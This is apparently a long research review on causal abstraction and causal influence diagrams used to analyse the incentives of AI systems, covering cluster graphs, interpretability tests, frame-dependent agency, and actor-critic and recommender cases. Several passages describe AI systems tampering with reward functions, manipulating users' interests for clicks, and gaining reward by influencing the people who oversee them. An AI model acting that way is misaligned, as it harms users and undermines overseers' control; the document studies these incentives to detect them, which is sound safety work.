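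- A grid has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Nobody can set one count without restricting the other, which breaks the rule that variables should be logically independent.

The strictest definition is constructive abstraction. The modeler divides the low-level variables into separate clusters, computes each high-level variable from its own cluster, and may discard one leftover cluster. This formalizes merging and omitting nodes. A diagram with one node for clicks and another for engagement, defined as clicks plus viewing time, is not a constructive abstraction because clicks contribute to both nodes. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice, and they conjecture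 that every strong abstraction is constructive under some minor technical conditions.

### Measuring how wrong a coarse model is

Few real models pass any of these tests exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use El Niño as an example. A high-level model with a few types of wind pattern and a few types of sea temperature pattern predicts only roughly what the detailed maps would show.

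They measure the error as the distance between the results of the two routes:

error = max over u and i of distance[τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), ω(i))],

where the analyst picks the σ that makes the error smallest. A model is an α-approximate abstraction if its error is at most α, and an error of zero means that it is a τ-abstraction. For probabilistic models, one can average over the noise instead of taking the worst case, or ask how often the error exceeds some threshold.

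Taking the worst case over interventions can seem too strict because it includes unrealistic ones. For example, one could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way to carry out a high-level intervention, and they average the error over those ways.

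For an AI system, this average can be dangerously low. In the earlier example with calm and heated feeds, the coarse value "engaged" covers both absorbed users, whose well-being is 8, and agitated users, whose well-being is 2. The coarse model assigns them all 7.25, the mean well-being of engaged users under the calm feed, so its error for "engaged" depends on how users come to be engaged.

| Way of averaging | Error in well-being |
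|---|---|
| Mix of engaged users under the calm feed | 1.3 |
| Mix of engaged users under the heated feed | 4.75 |
| Worst case | 5.25 |

An analyst who estimated the intervention distribution from data on the calm feed would report an error of 1.3. But a system rewarded for clicks chooses the heated feed, which more than triples the error. An analyst modeling a heater knows the mechanism and can be confident that it won't freeze half the room. But an optimizer selects the mechanism, so it is safer to report the worst-case error over what it can do.

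The modeler also chooses the distance. Beckers and colleagues leave it open because researchers care about different variables and can give zero weight to the ones that don't interest them. In the feed example, a distance that counted only clicks would give "engaged" an error of zero, since all engaged users click at the same rate.

Errors can also grow when a modeler abstracts from a low-level model that is slightly wrong. A model of the election that is off by one vote may predict the wrong winner. If τ can magnify low-level differences by a factor of up to k, a low-level error of α can become a high-level error of kα.

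### Clustering the nodes of a graph

All the definitions so far need the functions, or at least the results of interventions. But people usually draw a causal influence diagram before they know these things, so it would help to have a version that uses only the graph. Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, provide one. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.)

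The modeler divides the variables into clusters and draws one node for each cluster. An arrow runs from one cluster to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two clusters if a hidden cause affects a variable in each. The resulting graph must have no cycles.

The last requirement rules out some natural choices. In the fuller recommender diagram, for example, merging original and influenced opinions into one "opinions" node creates a cycle from opinions to the system's model of them, to posts, and back to opinions.

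Anand and colleagues prove that d-separation is sound and complete for these clustered graphs. If two clusters are d-separated in the clustered graph, they are also d-separated in every detailed graph that could have produced it. If they are d-connected, they are d-connected in at least one such detailed graph, but perhaps not in the true one, so clustering can hide an independence. The standard rules for calculating the effects of interventions from observational data also remain valid, as does counterfactual reasoning about whole clusters.

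Merging variables can hide an independence. Suppose that posts affect a user's taste in entertainment but not their political views, and that political views affect clicks but taste does not. Posts and clicks are then independent. If the modeler merges taste and views into "opinion", the graph becomes posts → opinion → clicks, which no longer shows this independence.

Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, look for clusterings that avoid this kind of loss. They call a cluster coherent if every variable with an arrow into it has a directed path through it to every variable the cluster affects. The "opinion" cluster is not coherent, because no path leads from posts through taste or views to clicks. Their main results are about whether an effect is identifiable, meaning that one can calculate it from the graph and observational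 data alone. An effect that is identifiable in an acyclic clustered graph is also identifiable in the original, but the reverse isn't always true. They show that it is true when the clusters are coherent and meet some further conditions about hidden causes, as long as the effect doesn't involve the clustered variables themselves. A modeler who finds that such an effect isn't identifiable in the clustered graph can then conclude that it isn't identifiable in the original either.

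The ban on cycles can also be avoided. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends d-separation and the rules for interventions to clustered graphs that contain cycles. The only requirement is that no cycle consists entirely of single-variable clusters, since the detailed graph would then contain a cycle too. A cycle through the merged "opinions" node meets this requirement because the node contains two variables. A conclusion passes the paper's test only if it holds in every detailed graph compatible with the clustered one. This suits a modeler who knows that opinions and posts influence each other but can't say exactly how. However, the clustered graph is still not a causal influence diagram, and the incentive tests would need their own extension to cycles.

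### Merging nodes and merging values

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) show in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* that, under the definitions based on τ, a clustered graph corresponds to a consistent abstraction that covers every variable and maps values one to one, so each merged node must keep every combination of its members' values.

A modeler can merge LDL and HDL into one node in two ways, and both give the diagram diet → cholesterol → heart disease. The node's value can be the pair of levels, such as "low LDL, high HDL". This works because setting the pair has a single effect on heart disease. Or the value can be the total, which discards the difference between "low LDL, high HDL" and "high LDL, low HDL". The guarantees for clustered graphs apply to the pair but not automatically to the total, so the modeler has to specify what values a merged node takes and check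 that any values merged within it have the same effects.

Another limitation of clustered graphs is that every variable must belong to a cluster. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. A researcher who can't measure tar wants to leave it out. Clustering tar with smoking or pollution makes it impossible to intervene on those two causes independently. Clustering it with one of the illnesses makes that illness appear to cause the other.

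Schooltink and Zennaro solve this with a partial cluster graph, which lets the modeler drop tar. Smoking and pollution each get an arrow to both illnesses, and a dashed arrow joins the illnesses because tar was a common cause of both. Without it, the graph would wrongly imply that the illnesses are independent given smoking and pollution. They prove that partial cluster graphs correspond to consistent abstractions with one-to-one value maps, including those that omit variables. If omitting a node from a causal influence diagram calls for a dashed arrow, the modeler should put the node back before running the incentive tests.

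### Is the test too easy to pass?

The most serious objection to the theory comes from research on neural networks. Interpretability researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The low-level variables are the network's activations, and the high-level variables are the algorithm's steps. In a typical experiment, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which it does.

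Networks rarely store each step of an algorithm in its own set of neurons, so researchers first use an invertible function to re-express the activations in new coordinates. They usually require this function to be linear, although the definition of abstraction doesn't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer retains all the information about the input, that every layer can lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

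The function can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform. Since each layer retains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and arrange the coordinates so that swapping them has the predicted effect.

Sutter and colleagues show that such functions can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two named people who find something, one of whom gives it to the other, and must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the recipient. With a powerful enough non-linear function, the function's accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on an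 untrained network. Linear functions, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy on the name task only with the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training.

Modelers of incentives face a version of this problem. The variable "in a state that leads to a click", raised earlier as an objection to proportionality, also passes the test, because it is defined by whether a click follows. A coarse variable can therefore commute with intervention without describing anything of interest.

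One reply is to limit the permitted functions in advance. Sutter and colleagues themselves suggest linear functions where there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. How safe that is remains disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but cites small recurrent networks that do. It connects the question to which operations on the low-level system should count as evidence of an abstraction, which is again the issue of allowed interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem uses a relaxed definition that tests only internal states the network could reach from some input.

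Another reply is to require the translation function to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the function on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A function that picked out the network's real variable should not depend on the names. This check is promising but not decisive, because the functions generalized to unseen test data in the other experiments, and Sutter and colleagues don't yet know why.

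The objection is much weaker when the modeler fixes τ before looking at the results. Adding up votes or recording a survey answer leaves no room for a hidden computation, and a variable defined this way can easily fail the test, as total cholesterol does. The objection is strongest for nodes that stand for something inside an AI system, such as its model of the user's opinions, because the analyst has to search the network's activations for the variable. A flexible enough search will find it whether or not the network uses it.

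### Models that contain decisions

Beckers and Halpern define abstraction for models with no decision or utility nodes, in which a function determines each variable's value. The test therefore applies to a causal influence diagram only once the agent has adopted a policy. But analyzing incentives requires comparing policies, so a coarse model that is correct for one policy is not enough.

Clustering can also change what the agent appears to observe. For example, a recommender might receive a reward of 1 when its post matches the user's opinion and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to hold either of two opinions, and the recommender observes only its own model of the user, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Its best policy earns 0.8 on average. If we merge the opinion and the recommender's model of it into one node that keeps both values, the diagram still gives correct predictions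 for every policy the recommender could really follow. But the arrow from the merged node to the decision now means that the recommender observes the user's actual opinion, so the best policy in the diagram earns 1.

Treating the adoption of a policy as an intervention solves this problem. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition requires every allowed high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. A policy that takes the user's true opinion as input has no such counterpart, so it isn't allowed, and the best remaining policy scores 0.8 again.

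Some research already applies abstraction to decision problems. Schooltink and Zennaro cite work that relates bandit problems at several levels of abstraction. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues go further in their simulation of countries voting on pollution by letting the agents adapt to each intervention before comparing the two models.

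## The view that no single diagram is right

Several diagrams of the same system can pass the tests of causal abstraction, and those tests don't determine which is best. Some researchers conclude that no single diagram is right. In the practical version of this view, the best diagram depends on what the modeler wants to show. In a stronger version, even whether a system is an agent depends on how the modeler chooses to describe it.

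### Choosing a diagram for its purpose

The practical version appears in an early comparison of proposals for building safe AI. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams of about a dozen "frameworks", meaning ways of training an AI system or placing it in an environment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at a wide range of mental tasks.)

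On this view, a diagram has to meet two conditions to be accurate. A directed path should run from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. And if two variables are statistically dependent given some others, the graph must not d-separate them given those others. Within these limits, the modeler can merge, split or omit variables, and has to trade detail against a clear overall picture.

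For example, the basic diagram of reinforcement learning has one node for the state of the environment at each step. Another diagram splits this node into the current settings of the reward function and everything else. Both diagrams can be accurate, but only the second shows that the system could get more reward by changing the reward function.

Other choices are more constrained. In reward modeling, a person gives feedback on a system's behavior, and developers train a model on that feedback to produce the system's rewards. Everitt and colleagues omit the node for the reward model to keep the diagram simple, but they have to include one for the person's preferences, because the preferences influence every piece of feedback and so make the pieces correlated.

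Diagrams are easiest to compare when they describe similar things in similar detail. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and share the same rewards, but only the person knows what the rewards depend on, and the system must learn this by watching the person. In its diagram, an arrow runs directly from the person's preferences to the rewards, whereas in reward modeling the path goes through the feedback. This reflects a difference between the designs themselves, since corrupted feedback would change what earns reward in reward modeling but not in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

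The comparison with iterated distillation and amplification is harder. In that framework, a weaker system answers simple sub-questions, a person combines them to answer a hard question, and developers train a stronger system to give the combined answer. Its diagram therefore shows what the stronger system learns from, while the diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't specify how the system learns the person's preferences.

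Someone might use these two diagrams to check whether each system could gain by influencing the person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a path runs from the system's action through the shared environment and the person's later actions to the rewards. The amplification diagram has no such path, because the stronger system's answer doesn't affect the answer it is compared with. This difference doesn't show that amplification is safer, since one diagram covers a long interaction and the other a single training question. Everitt and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper how a path can appear when people act on a system's answers. If traders trust a system that predicts a company's collapse, the prediction may cause the collapse and earn the system full reward.

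Modelers can reasonably keep several diagrams of one system for different purposes, as long as nobody mistakes a difference in detail for a difference in the system's design. The weakness of this practical view is that modelers must know which features are important before they can choose a diagram that shows them. A modeler who is confident that nobody can tamper with the reward function will probably fold it into the state, and the resulting diagram will give no reason to doubt that assumption.

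### Agency relative to a frame

Everitt and colleagues treat a system as an agent when doing so predicts its behavior well. They call its utility a kind of fiction, because a system whose policy developers have frozen may no longer receive any reward. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further and argues that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first adopting a frame. It uses an existing definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to them. It argues that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice.

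The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. With a learning algorithm, one could similarly draw the agent's boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice of boundary can change which policy counts as optimal for the agent.

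The usual formalism doesn't determine which part of a system is the agent, either. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past interactions to actions, and an environment as a function from past interactions to observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For example, a recommender can be described as an agent that acts on its user by showing posts, but the user can equally well be described as an agent who acts on the recommender by clicking.

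A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not. To draw this distinction in general, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* relies on Kenton and colleagues' agent discovery algorithms, whose results depend on which variables the modeler includes.

An observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be described as having that setting as its goal, and a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behavior. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

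Whether a policy adapts depends on which changes the observer counts. Suppose a policy always gives the same output for the same input. It adapts if the observer counts changes in output when the input changes, but not if the observer counts only changes to the rule that maps inputs to outputs.

A frame is the set of these four choices. The paper argues philosophically that agency depends on a frame. It leaves to later work a mathematical definition of a frame, a formal proof of this dependence, and a principle for choosing between frames.

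Needing a frame doesn't mean that different frames will give different answers. For the source of action, the paper claims only that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. A system could still count as an agent in every plausible frame, or in none. The argument shows that an analyst should state the frame, but not that the answer for any particular AI system will change with it.

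### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues give a small example in which the labels do change. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer (B), a manufacturer builds the thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect (C). The causal chain is B → T → C. Three modelers study this process with different variables and apply the discovery algorithms:

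| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | What the modeler concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | The designer chose a blueprint to get correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | Someone chose this kind of thermometer to get correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | The designer chose a blueprint to get this kind of thermometer |

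A modeler who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if manufacturers read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is a decision node. The thermometer is a chance node because the designer cares about it only as a means to correct readings.

When the diagram omits the blueprint, the thermometer appears to respond to the change of scale. This doesn't contradict the full model, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in the two models. In the full model, the mechanism is the rule by which manufacturers turn a blueprint into a thermometer, and this rule stays the same when the scale changes. Without the blueprint, it is the distribution of thermometers that get built, which changes with the scale.

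When the diagram omits whether readings are correct, the thermometer looks like something the designer values for its own sake. The modeler would have to cut the link between the thermometer and correct readings, and see whether the designer stopped caring about the thermometer, to rule this out, but that link isn't in the diagram. "Utility" here means only that the designer's interest doesn't go through any other variable in the diagram.

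All three conclusions are reasonable, but the full model is the most informative. One can work out from it what the two smaller models would show, but cannot recover it from either of them. Even the full model can be extended. If the designer cares about correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell, adding a node for sales would turn correctness into a chance node too.

### Does "relative" mean "arbitrary"?

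*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* repeatedly describes the choice of frame as arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. Speed is also relative. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and may be moving at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the track. But everyone who measures against the track gets the same speed, and a simple rule converts between the two measurements.

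Nobody has yet worked out conversion rules like this for agency in general. The thermometer example suggests they could exist, since the labels shift predictably when a modeler leaves out a particular variable. With such rules, two modelers with different frames could check whether they disagreed about the system or had only described it differently.

"Arbitrary" can mean that a different choice was possible, or that there is no good reason to prefer one choice over another. The paper's examples support the first, weaker meaning. It calls the rock's supposed goals meaningless, so it does not treat all frames as equally good. It also suggests that one might choose frames by how well they help predict or explain behavior.

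Experiments can also rule out some descriptions. Suppose someone thinks the broken thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. An experimenter could test this by rewiring the heating so that a setting of 20 heats the room to 30 degrees. A system with that goal would change its setting, but the broken thermostat would not. Saying that its goal is to output the number 20 would still fit the result, but would only restate what it does.

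Researchers who use causal models have a general reply to the charge of arbitrariness. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) accept that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it directs the argument to the right question, namely which model best represents the aspects of the world that people want to reason about.

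As Halpern and Hitchcock argue, once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines the causal relations between them. If two analysts measure a user's opinion with the same survey question and set the recommender's posts in the same way, but predict different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

A natural reply is that the disagreement was about which variables to use. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a recommender favors political posts. The analyst counts a post as political if it mentions certain topics, and tests the recommender by swapping the topics while keeping the tone the same. The recommender's choices don't change, and anyone who repeats the test gets the same result. But the recommender favors angry posts, and most of the angry posts on the site are political. The analyst's finding about topics is objective and correct, but it misses the effect of tone.

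This rejoinder shows that agreement on causal facts is not enough, but it doesn't show that the choice of variables is arbitrary. The analyst's model has a detectable fault, because the recommender's choices vary in ways that no variable in the model explains and that a node for tone would explain. The philosophical rules for good variables exclude other candidates, and the purpose of the analysis excludes more. Several acceptable diagrams may remain, and the analyst might not discover a missing variable until the system meets conditions that nobody tested. So people can criticize a choice of variables and test it against evidence, even though they may not all settle on the same one.

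### Could the system supply the variables?

If people can't agree on a frame, they could try using the AI system's own variables instead of a human's, since a capable system must represent its environment somehow. Several theorems appear to support this idea.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that any agent that chooses well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If the agent always chooses optimally, an experimenter can recover the exact causal graph and probabilities of everything upstream of the utility from the agent's choices alone after each change. If it chooses slightly worse, the recovered model is approximate, and for small departures from optimal choice, the errors grow in proportion to the departure.

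In an example with invented numbers, a system decides whether to send a mechanic to a pump it can't observe. Compared with doing nothing, sending the mechanic gains 1 if the pump has overheated and loses 1 if it hasn't. When a certain valve is closed, the pump overheats with probability 0.8. The experimenter doesn't know this probability.

The experimenter closes the valve and tells the system, which sends the mechanic because the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The experimenter then tells the system that, with probability 1 − q, someone has cooled the pump so that it can't have overheated. The expected gain from sending the mechanic is now 0.6q − (1 − q). This is positive only when q is above 0.625, so an optimal system changes its decision at that point. If p is the unknown probability of overheating when the valve is closed and nobody cools the pump, the decision changes at q = 1/(2p),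 so an experimenter who sees it change at 0.625 can infer that p is 0.8. A similar experiment with the valve open might give a probability of 0.3. The experimenter would then know from the system's decisions alone that the valve affects overheating.

But the experimenter had to start with the valve and the pump. The theorem makes strong assumptions about variables:

- The environment consists of a given set of variables, each with finitely many values, that includes every common cause of any two of them.
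- The agent copes with changes to every one of these variables and with random mixtures of such changes. Changes that add or remove variables don't count.
- The experimenter knows the utility function.
- The decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility.

The procedure therefore recovers the arrows between variables that the experimenter supplied. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model in those variables, but not that the agent uses those variables internally. The procedure would also recover a graph for any other set of variables that met the conditions.

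The last assumption is a particular problem for incentive analysis because it rules out every path from the decision through a chance variable to the utility, and an instrumental control incentive on that variable requires such a path. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a recommender that changes opinions to get clicks, although, according to the paper, the result can probably be extended to such cases.

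Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for environments in which actions do affect later states. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n stages. The experimenter offers it a choice between two goals, for example that a certain action leads to a certain state at most r times in a series of attempts, or more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches shows roughly how likely the transition is. For a transition with true probability P, the error in this estimate is at most

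√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of 101 stages, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. By contrast, nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only known to be good at goals it must achieve in a single step.

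This result also starts from a fixed list of states and actions, and it assumes that the agent observes the state fully. If a state contains two variables at the same moment, such as a user's mood and attention, the recovered probabilities generally don't determine which affects the other. The result describes how the environment really works. To recover the agent's own picture of it, Richens and colleagues would have to assume that the agent has such a picture and acts almost optimally according to it. They note that researchers who look for world models inside a network also have to assume a set of states or learn one from the network's activations. It can then be unclear whether the world model is in the network or in the tool for reading it.

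*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to showing that agents would settle on the same frame. Its results cover agents that observe only part of their environment and perform well on average rather than in every case. Under additional assumptions, including that agents keep no unnecessary distinctions, any two agents whose performance approaches the best possible must come to divide situations into the same groups, as far as their decisions require.

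However, the agents agree only up to an invertible recoding, so each may label the groups in its own way. Agreement on the groups doesn't determine the variables. As Spirtes's example of the two particles showed, two sets of variables can contain the same information and still differ in what it means to change one variable alone.

The agents must also be tested on the same tasks. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never test the difference. For example, the recommender with calm and heated feeds does not need to distinguish absorbed users from agitated ones, so an overseer who adopted its variables would lose that distinction.

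The distinctions a system makes are more useful for checking a diagram that people have drawn. If a recommender treats two groups of users differently and the analyst has merged them into one node, that is a reason to split the node.

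## Published cases where the choice of nodes changed the verdict

Splitting a node can reveal an incentive, but a more detailed diagram does not always give a better verdict. In one published case, researchers found an incentive only after removing part of the AI system from the diagram, and in another only after adding a variable that the system did not represent.

### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts that learn together. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues analyze the simplest version, in which the system acts only once. The actor's action (A) affects the state of the world (S), which determines the reward (R). The critic's output (Q) is a list of predicted rewards, one for each action, and Y = Q(A) is the prediction for the action the actor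 took. The actor's utility is Y. The critic's utility is

W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its utility.

Yet the system as a whole pursues reward and, in any practical sense, tries to influence the state to get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state is whether a machine works, and that the system can repair the machine or leave it alone. The machine works with probability 0.7 if repaired and 0.2 if not. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the machine works and 0.1 if it doesn't. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for repairing the machine and 0.26 for leaving it alone, so the actor repairs it. If repairs usually broke the machine, a retrained critic would make different predictions and the actor would leave the machine alone.

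In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because a reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system misses the system's incentive to control the state and the reward. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice, A, as a chance node. The only directed path from the decision, Q, to the utility, W, is Q → Y → W. The state, S, and the reward, R, lie on a different path, A → S → R → W, so according to the graphical test, the system has no instrumental control incentive on either.

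The actor follows the critic's advice, but this model has no arrow from Q to A because the actor adapts to the critic during training. The dependence is therefore between their policies. It appears in the mechanism graph as an arrow from the critic's policy to the actor's, and an ordinary diagram doesn't show it.

Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithms produce a diagram with the same nodes and arrows but two agents. A is now a decision with utility Y, and Q is a decision with utility W. This diagram is accurate, but the incentive tests apply only to diagrams with one decision and one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that someone who ignored this restriction and checked each agent against its own utility would again find no incentive on the state. The critic learns how actions affect the state but doesn't act on the world, while the actor acts but only follows the critic.

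Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and both original utilities. Its one agent has decision A and utility R, connected by the path A → S → R. The test detects the expected incentive in this diagram.

| Diagram | Decisions | Paths from each decision to its agent's utility | Result of the incentive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Q | Q → Y → W | No incentive on state or reward |
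| Actor and critic as two agents | A and Q | A → Y, and Q → Y → W | The test does not apply |
| Whole system as one agent | A | A → S → R | Incentive on state and reward |

Kenton and colleagues did not explain why a modeler may leave out the critic, but Jørgensen and colleagues justify doing so for a version with two actions and two states. They prove that the coarse diagram is a strong abstraction of the two-agent one, using a form of causal abstraction that covers policies as well as ordinary variables. The actor in the detailed model picks the same action as a single agent that maximizes reward, whatever the probabilities of the states and rewards.

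The proof assumes that the critic has finished learning and predicts accurately. If a half-trained critic wrongly predicted 0.8 for leaving the machine alone, the actor would do so, while the coarse model would still predict a repair. The coarse model also can't represent an overseer who tries to correct the system by changing the critic's predictions, because it has no node for them. The two-agent diagram is better for studying such corrections, even though the incentive test doesn't apply to it.

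Adding detail can therefore take a diagram outside the class for which anyone has proved a test, even when the detail is accurate. The analyst should then look for a coarser diagram that passes the abstraction test. Relabeling one of the decisions as a chance node would repeat the mistake that hid the incentive, even though it also produces a diagram that fits the proven test.

### When several agents act together

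Merging agents into one decision can make a diagram predict the wrong behavior, even when the agents have identical goals. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. When both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both, so a diagram with one merged decision would not predict this outcome.

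The merged diagram becomes correct if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. So whether a modeler can merge two agents may depend on how they reason about each other, which the arrows don't show.

A test designed for several agents would avoid the need to merge them, and Kenton and colleagues call for one that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic on the state and reward. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also makes the analysis of incentives in multi-agent systems the priority for future work, but warns that the single-agent definitions won't be easy to extend. For example, the value of information is never negative for a single agent, but it can be negative when other agents know that the agent has it. A gambler who is offered generous odds on a coin toss will lose the chance to bet if the person offering them learns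 that the gambler has already seen the coin. A game can also have several equilibria, so a definition would have to specify whether an incentive must be present in all of them or only in some.

The multi-agent test that Kenton and colleagues wanted still seems to be missing, though later research has made progress on related problems. Mishra and colleagues use their theory of interventions in games to evaluate incentives and change them to meet a designer's specifications. Jørgensen and colleagues solved the actor-critic puzzle in 2026, but they did so by reducing the two agents to one. Researchers still use the single-decision test. *MONA* (2025), for example, uses it to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that rewards each action based on its immediate result and an overseer's approval.

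### A recommender with and without preferences

The coarse diagram gave the better verdict in the actor-critic case, but in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a diagram is misleading because it has too few variables.

The first diagram, which the paper calls naive, contains only the variables that engineers use when they train a recommender by reinforcement learning. The state at step x, Sₓ, records how the user responded to recent recommendations. The system sees this record and makes a recommendation, Aₓ. The record and the recommendation determine the next state, Sₓ₊₁, and the reward, Rₓ, depends on how the record has changed, for example on whether it contains a new click. Every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through these records, as in Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ. According to the test, the system has an incentive to influence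 the record of clicks, which is what the designers intended.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two hypothetical students to show what the naive diagram leaves out. Alice and Bob have each received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, so the naive diagram predicts that they will respond the same way to an article about federal politics, but Alice is more likely to click on it.

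The extended diagram adds a node, θₓ, for the interests that the record doesn't capture. An arrow runs from θₓ to the next state, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what they want to read. This creates a new path:

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁.

A recommendation can change the user's interests, which affect the response to the next recommendation and so the next reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests. The naive diagram can't show this incentive because it has no node for those interests.

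The naive diagram's arrows would still be wrong if its state recorded every past recommendation, though it might then predict clicks better. If engineers edited that record without showing the user anything new, the diagram would predict a change in the user's later clicks, even though the user's interests had not changed.

The position of the new node also affects which remedies are available. Some researchers had grouped user manipulation with reward tampering, in which a system changes the function that calculates its reward. In the extended diagram, however, the reward function is fixed, and the user's interests affect how one state leads to the next. Several remedies for reward tampering work only if the hidden quantity the system might tamper with does not affect the states it observes. A recommender can't meet this condition because its states include clicks, which depend on the user's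 interests. If engineers removed the clicks, the system would have nothing to learn from.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think rewarding predicted clicks could work in principle, but they object that a model of the user's original interests goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system, it would keep recommending too little political content.

### What the simulated recommender learned

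A system won't necessarily use a path that appears in the diagram, so Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish two claims. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence the user's interests in a way that increases its expected reward. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on the user's interests. The second definition resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues use to discover agents.

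To see whether exploitation could happen, they built a small simulation. In each episode, the system made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It received a reward of 1 for each click. There were five users, with these initial probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
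| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the user became more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users.

The system learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic version, without a neural network, because it provably converges towards the best policy. They then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. They compared it with a policy that always recommended at random and one that recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck to whichever source had the highest click rate so far.

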